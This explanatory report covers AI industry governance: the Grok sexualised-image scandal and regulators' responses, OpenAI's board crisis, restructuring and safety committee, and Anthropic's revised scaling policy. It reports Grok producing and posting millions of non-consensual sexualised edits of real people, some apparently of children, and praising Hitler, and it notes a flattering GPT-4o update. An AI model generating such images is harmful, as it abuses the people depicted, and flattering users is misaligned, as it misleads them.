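Elon Musk's xAI advertised looser limits from the start, while OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's limits after users complained. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and launched its chatbot, Grok, that November, a year after ChatGPT. The company had to win users from bigger rivals, and its main advantage was X (formerly Twitter), which Musk already owned and xAI bought in March 2025. Grok has an account on X and replies publicly to posts, so millions of people came across it without looking for an AI product.

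### Permissiveness as a selling point

When xAI launched Grok, it promised that the chatbot would answer "spicy" questions that other AI systems refused. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes Grok as having started out as an "anti-woke" novelty. In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexually suggestive material to its image and video generator. This made commercial sense for a late entrant, which may find it easier to offer what its rivals refuse to than to build a better model.

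The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. The team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. X had its own moderators, so this team did not include everyone who worked on safety, but it was very small for a product marketed as willing to take risks.

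### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July, without a system card. The day before, Grok's account on X had praised Hitler, which xAI blamed on a faulty update. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, though he conceded that his own employer, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices too.

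Both critics worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders couldn't judge those tests because xAI had not published the results.

xAI published a model card on 20 August, 42 days after the release, along with a finished safety framework that it had originally promised for May. The card covered Grok's refusals of harmful requests, its honesty and its knowledge of subjects such as biology and hacking. Publishing it on time would have been better practice, but it would probably have told outsiders little about the next problem, which came from editing photographs.

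### From a new feature to millions of images

In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread. Most of the people shown were women, and some were children. Musk joined in at first by reposting bikini pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

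The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies a total of about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

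CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 pictures in its sample. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes about age. Vergnolle overstates the finding by writing that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH estimated how many images appeared to sexualise children, and legal definitions of abuse material vary. It also did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so the three million figure can't be read as a count of victims.

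The New York Times (2026) made a separate, deliberately conservative estimate that counted only sexualised images of women. It found at least 1.8 million over nine days, or 41% of Grok's image posts. A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it analysed from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 81% of those people appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. The three studies define their categories differently, but all found that sexualised pictures were a large part of what people used the feature for.

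### The paywall and the later limits

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. The criticism was fair, because subscribers could still make them and anyone could still use the separate Grok app for free. The paywall also gave people who wanted such images a reason to subscribe, although a paywall does reduce casual use and leaves payment details that could help police trace an offender.

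Five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images where they were illegal. By then, two countries had blocked Grok and California was opening an investigation. xAI evidently could have filtered these requests before launching the feature.

The new limits worked better on X than elsewhere. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the separate Grok app still undressed real people. Later in January, Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three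 million sexualised images this month according to research*.

### Blocks within two weeks, investigations without an end

The table counts days from 29 December 2025, the date CCDH gives for the feature's launch. Some users had requested such edits a few days earlier.

| Authority or claimant | Legal power | First formal step | Days | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Rules for online service operators | Blocked Grok, 10 January | 12 | Lifted the block on 1 February, with conditions |
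| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act | Blocked Grok, 11 January | 13 | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act | Investigation, 12 January | 14 | Open when last updated in October; no fine known |
| California attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business | Investigation, 14 January | 16 | Order to stop sent on 16 January; no penalty known |
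| Ashley St. Clair, private claimant | Product liability and public nuisance | Lawsuit, 15 January | 17 | No ruling on liability known |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation, 26 January | 28 | Undecided; no fine |

The blocks were the fastest response and the only one that immediately shut xAI out of a market. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days. All three governments restored access after the company promised safeguards. But a block also stops people who use Grok for ordinary work, and users can often get around it.

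Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, could investigate how the images spread on X because the Online Safety Act covers material that users share with one another. But it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's separate Grok service, Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February. An image that a chatbot makes privately, without searching the web, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Creating an intimate image without consent, or asking for one to be created, became a crime in the UK on 6 February, after most of the damage had been done.

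Ofcom used its legal power to demand information from X and ran its own tests of Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It found that some pornography on X was visible to accounts that had not been verified as belonging to adults. X fixed this, though the fault had little to do with Grok. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content to move faster. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows no provisional finding nine months after the investigation began. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site in serious cases.

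The European Commission may have a simpler case because it could find a breach of the Digital Services Act without proving that each image was illegal. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Platforms must also send the Commission a special report before adding a feature that could critically change those risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

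Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". If the Commission confirms this, X skipped the one step that required it to consider Grok's dangers before launch. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, before the image episode, it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, as Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reports.

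Two data protection authorities also opened inquiries, the UK's ICO on 3 February and Ireland's Data Protection Commission two weeks later. The ICO is investigating whether X and xAI processed people's personal data lawfully and built in proper safeguards. Its inquiry covers the making of the images, which Ofcom's case does not.

In the United States, California acted first. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding stronger protections. A federal law, the Take It Down Act, already made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, but its requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint did not apply until May 2026.

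St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, alleges that Grok kept producing sexualised images of her after she objected. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim in Texas. Vergnolle also cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and claims that it left out "industry-standard guardrails". The courts have yet to test these allegations.

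### User responsibility and free expression

X mainly argues that the person who asks for an illegal image is responsible for it. In early January it warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X also says it removes illegal material, suspends offenders and cooperates with the authorities, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*.

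The argument for holding users responsible is stronger for a site that stores other people's uploads than for Grok, which made the sexualised images and posted them from its own account. xAI also decides which requests Grok refuses. Users who ask for such images still deserve blame, and punishing them may deter others, but suspending a user afterwards does little for the person depicted, because others may already have copied the image.

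Musk's other defence is free expression, and he accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. The concern has some substance, because a rule against every altered picture of a real person would also apply to political satire, and Ofcom cites freedom of expression as a reason to be careful about blocking a site. Free expression is a weaker defence of undressing private individuals without their consent, and weaker still for images of children. The January filter was also much narrower than a ban on X or on political speech.

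### SpaceX inherits the dispute

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and took on the disputes over Grok. It then prepared to sell shares to the public in June. Its prospectus had to describe material legal proceedings, including those the company knew a government was considering, so the cases could matter to investors even if no regulator imposed a fine.

French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. They suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before the listing, Le Monde reported in March, and they alerted US authorities. X has denied wrongdoing and called the search political. The suspicion is hard to prove, because a scandal can raise usage even if nobody planned it.

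xAI announced $20 billion of new funding on 6 January, while the images were still spreading. Investors had probably agreed most of the terms earlier, so the deal is weak evidence of how they viewed the scandal, but it left the company well able to afford lawyers and fines.

### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

The scandal also led to a new law. The EU added the ban to its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package that also postponed some of the Act's other duties. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) sets out how it applies to suppliers, who may not:

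- put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content;
- put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it.

The second rule matters most for frontier labs. xAI could argue that it built Grok for general use, so a ban based only on purpose might not cover it. Companies must now have adequate technical safeguards, such as tools that detect abuse, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. A lab can rarely check whether the person in a photograph has consented, so refusing all such requests may be safest.

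The ban also applies to those who use a system to make the images, but how far it reaches private individuals is less clear because the AI Act generally exempts purely personal use. National criminal law may matter more for them. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to an authority or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services.

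Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the existing one against X. The ban does fill a gap, because the Digital Services Act case concerns Grok as part of X, while the ban also covers a separate app that never posts its images publicly. But the ban does not require a regulator to approve a product before launch, so a company could still release a product with a weak filter and fix it only after people complain.

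Enforcement has begun slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

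## OpenAI: from non-profit laboratory to public benefit corporation

Regulators and claimants challenged ChatGPT and Grok only after millions of people were using them. OpenAI's founders had tried to build a check on commercial pressure into the organisation by giving control to a non-profit board with no shareholders to satisfy. That board survived restructurings in 2019 and 2025, but it came to oversee a business in which investors, staff and Microsoft had large sums at stake.

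### A charity that needed expensive computers

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A non-profit can't pay out profits to owners, so OpenAI's directors had no investors pressing them for revenue, but they also had only donors to pay for research. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI says it received about $130 million in donations. Musk gave about $38 million of that, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that it had to become more commercial because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of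 computing. Donations probably would not have covered that, but this doesn't settle what the organisation should have offered investors in return.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. Investors and staff could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their money. If one of them put in $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $2 billion.

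Capping returns at 100 times the investment did little to reduce commercial pressure, because investors below the cap gained from each extra dollar of profit just as ordinary shareholders would. The cap mainly determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich.

The stronger protection was the non-profit board's control of the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In its operating agreement, the company advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

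Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023. It supplied the computing power and could use OpenAI's models in its own products, but its licence did not cover AGI. The non-profit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* puts Microsoft's investment since 2019 at more than $100 billion. Most reports give about $13 billion for its direct funding, so the larger figure probably includes data centres.

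### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. The four were Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. A majority of the board could legally dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, the other investors or the staff.

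Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had almost no warning of Altman's firing, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned.

Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. They may also have been loyal to him or angry at a decision that nobody had properly explained, so it's hard to tell how much the money mattered.

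Altman was back within four days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

Nobody had legally overruled the board, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on its decisions. The directors could have refused to give way, but they might then have controlled a non-profit with hardly any staff, while Microsoft employed the researchers and held a licence to the existing models.

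The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the previous board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him.

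That finding contradicts the popular story that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model. In a May 2024 interview, however, Toner claimed that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust did affect safety oversight, because directors can't judge whether a product is ready if they can't rely on the chief executive's information. Her account is difficult to check against the review because OpenAI has not published the full report. Still, the crisis tested the board's power to replace the chief executive rather than its power to block a particular release.

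### A promise of computing power, and silence on leaving

In July 2023 OpenAI had created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more machines. If total computing power tripled, for example, 20% of the original amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

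Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Unnamed people told Fortune that OpenAI never delivered the promised 20%. The team had no way to enforce the promise, and OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips for products.

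The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. They couldn't reveal that the promise existed, and if they refused to sign, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI that power. He may have signed them without reading that part, which would still be a serious lapse for a chief executive. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

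The agreements mattered for oversight because outsiders learn about rushed tests mainly from staff. The Washington Post's account of GPT-4o's one-week safety test, for example, depended on unnamed insiders. California has since given some AI employees legal protection when they report serious dangers.

### The 2024 plan and its reversal

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort back to Altman's dismissal and return. Investors had seen that a board they didn't elect could dismiss the chief executive without warning them. They also disliked the cap on their returns. People who invested in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years, and part of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank in 2025 also depended on the restructuring.

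Under the 2024 plan, OpenAI's business would have become a public benefit corporation outside the non-profit's control. The non-profit would have kept shares and spent its money on causes such as health care, education and science.

One objection was that a charity should be paid for giving up control of a company, because a controlling block of shares is usually worth more than the same number of shares without control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that this premium was at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). Others objected that no sum would be enough, because the mission required the non-profit to supervise how OpenAI developed AI.

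OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware non-profit, and California's Rob Bonta had authority because it operates in his state. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to help.

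In April 2025, a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, dropping the part of its plan that critics most opposed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable work.

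### The October 2025 recapitalisation

The revised deal closed on 28 October 2025. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the business, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation used at the time.

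The main financial change was the end of the cap. In the earlier example, an investor whose $10 million grew to $3 billion would now keep all of it, including the $2 billion that would once have gone to the non-profit. In return, the foundation owns a share of the business without having to wait for investors to reach their caps. This arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but may be worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as the cap's designers imagined. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up for some of that loss.

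The new agreement with Microsoft also ended the board's power to decide alone whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any such declaration.

### What the attorneys general secured

Bonta's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October. Jennings announced very similar commitments the next day.

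The foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of shares, Class N, so its control doesn't depend on keeping its 26% stake in the business. Both documents describe the power to appoint as "sole", but not the power to remove. Their wording therefore doesn't rule out other shareholders also being able to remove a director, although the foundation would choose the replacement.

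The memorandum contains no promise that the foundation will keep any particular percentage stake in the company. Bonta accepted the deal partly because he considered it financially fair to the non-profit.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the usual one for directors of a public benefit corporation, who balance the mission against those interests. But it applies only if someone recognises that a decision concerns safety. For example, OpenAI relied on a trial showing that users liked its flattering GPT-4o update when it decided to release it, and a board could easily have treated that as an ordinary product decision.

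The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can stop a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's, but can attend all the company's board meetings and see the same information as the company's directors.

The California memorandum adds several duties:

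- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote on directors.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense.
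- The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
- Independent directors must form a majority of the company's board.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
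- Directors who serve on both boards must have yearly training on their duty to the mission. The company's own compliance officer provides it, together with outside lawyers.

Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The memorandum is therefore much harder to abandon than a safety framework, which OpenAI can rewrite. The notice clause gives the attorney general three weeks to study any plan by the foundation to give up control, but no veto. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to change the plan or go to court.

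### From advisory committee to veto

The committee began with much less power. OpenAI formed it on 28 May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. Altman was one of its four members, along with the directors Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). He was therefore advising on the safety of decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman left the committee that September, when it gained the authority to delay launches.

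Even now, the Preparedness Framework usually leaves the first decision to Altman or someone he designates, and that decision stands unless the committee intervenes. This is faster than a board vote on every product, but to intervene, committee members have to learn of a problem and be willing to overrule the chief executive.

The extent of their role is somewhat unclear. The California memorandum required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee has final authority over releases. But in its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote only that its internal advisory group "may" review its conclusions and that the committee may oversee them. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must give the contract to the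 attorney general but doesn't have to publish it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee votes on every major model or hears only about the difficult ones.

No public record shows that the committee has used its power to halt a release. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents this as the company's decision and doesn't mention the committee. The committee's members may have influenced the decision privately, and the possibility of a veto may make managers more careful, but outsiders wouldn't be able to see either effect.

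### Overlapping boards and little disclosure

Weissman has called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Altman's dismissal is a partial counterexample, since the non-profit's directors did use their authority against the company's leader. It also gives later directors a reason to hesitate before doing the same.

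The most practical objection is that many of the same people sit on both boards. Taylor chairs both, and Altman is a director of both. When the 2025 deal closed, three of the safety committee's four members were also directors of the company whose releases they might have to stop. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position.

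Two members of the committee don't have this conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board and the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation lists him as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

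Christiano's appointment makes the arrangement more credible. He has warned that there is a real risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. But if the other three members have stayed the same, he and Kolter are still a minority of the committee. Christiano also kept his government job, where he has to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models.

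Delaware and California had both required that, within a year of the deal, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before that deadline. Delaware's condition requires two such directors, including the chair. California's refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, would mean someone already on the board in 2025. The difference seems minor, since a new and more independent member serves the rule's purpose at least as well.

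Aprill also complains that companies like OpenAI have to disclose so little that outsiders can't judge how well they govern themselves. The annual reports and the meetings with Bonta's office only partly address this. A report on the mission can leave out individual release decisions, and the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general to publish what he learns in the meetings.

Even so, Aprill considers the final agreements stronger than the earlier plan. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, called the duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions "a critical foundational requirement". The attorneys general kept the non-profit in control and gave its committee clearer powers, but they did much less to ensure that its directors would be willing to use those powers.

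### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and his company, xAI, now competes directly with OpenAI. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had broken the terms of his charitable donations and enriched themselves. He also sued Microsoft for allegedly helping them. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

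OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit, and its lawyer William Savitt called Musk's lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk had an obvious commercial interest, but that had no bearing on whether OpenAI had kept its promises to donors.

The court never decided that question. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the charity claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed his federal case in August 2024, so the charity claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. He testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. But OpenAI had publicly created the capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's first investment in 2019.

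The jury's verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late, so under the verdict form's instructions they skipped the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk was therefore correct that nobody had ruled on the merits, so OpenAI can't cite the verdict as proof that its restructuring was proper.

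Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis, explains that only the first phase of the lawsuit has ended, though some reports described the whole case as over. Musk and xAI still allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims because AI companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business, which Musk and xAI denied in August 2026. The judge has also appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute.

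Musk said he would appeal against the first verdict. Normally he would have to wait for the rest of the case to finish, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. She had not granted one by mid-August, and no later ruling appears to have changed the outcome.

### Plans to sell shares

The verdict removed one obstacle to a stock market listing, which OpenAI had wanted for some time. On 8 June 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent preliminary documents to the US securities regulator. A confidential filing lets a company discuss its draft prospectus with officials before investors see it, and doesn't commit it to selling shares.

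In November 2026 Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company would be ready to list in 2027. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, OpenAI was also trying to raise about $30 billion privately before Anthropic's listing, partly in case its own listing was delayed. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* quotes Brockman as saying the company would go public "when we feel is the right time for us".

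A listing would partly answer Aprill's complaint, because OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts and describe the foundation's powers as a risk to investors. It would also bring in many more shareholders who could lose money if the safety committee stopped a launch. They could sell their shares in protest, but under the California memorandum the foundation would keep appointing the directors unless its own board agreed to give up that right.

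## Anthropic: a changed pause pledge and a stock market listing

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. At Anthropic they created two checks on commercial pressure. In 2023 they published the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised to stop developing any model it couldn't make safe. They also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that investors would not choose most of the directors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this promise to stop, except in limited circumstances. That November it sold shares to the public, with the trust still in place.

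### The promise to stop

The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each capability threshold had a matching set of safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards, which meant stronger security against theft of the model and better filters against misuse.

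Anthropic tested its models as they became more capable. If the tests couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, the company had to have the matching safeguards ready before release. Without them, it had to hold the model back and, if necessary, stop training it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the pledge "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

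The pledge was an attempt to settle the delay calculation before anyone at the company knew how much profit (m) a delay would cost. It had some practical effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

But no outsider could enforce the promise. From October 2024, the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger.

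### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do by itself, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

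That condition will rarely apply while Anthropic and OpenAI are so close, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The condition also resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only the precautions it can take without losing its lead.

Anthropic added two kinds of public document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company, but makes no hard commitment to meet them. If a model can automate AI research, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals, which is much weaker than a duty to have safeguards in place. The company must also publish a Risk Report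 every three to six months, and the policy has rules for outside review of these reports.

The policy has kept changing. By April, Anthropic had met its roadmap goal of launching ambitious security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. Later that month, version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic. It also required the company to brief the trust regularly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the roadmap and the Risk Reports.

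Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others carry on. Gan's model partly supports his argument, but one lab's restraint still reduces the risk somewhat in that model.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it worrying because, if competition can justify dropping the promise, the promise was only good until it became expensive to keep. The post notes that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it withdrew it, 12 days after closing a $30 billion funding round. It acknowledges that the dates don't prove a connection.

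The critics also argue, more simply, that Anthropic had more to lose by the time it changed the pledge. It already had strong competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause was always going to make it lose ground to them.

### How the safety frameworks scored

Two months before the revision, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

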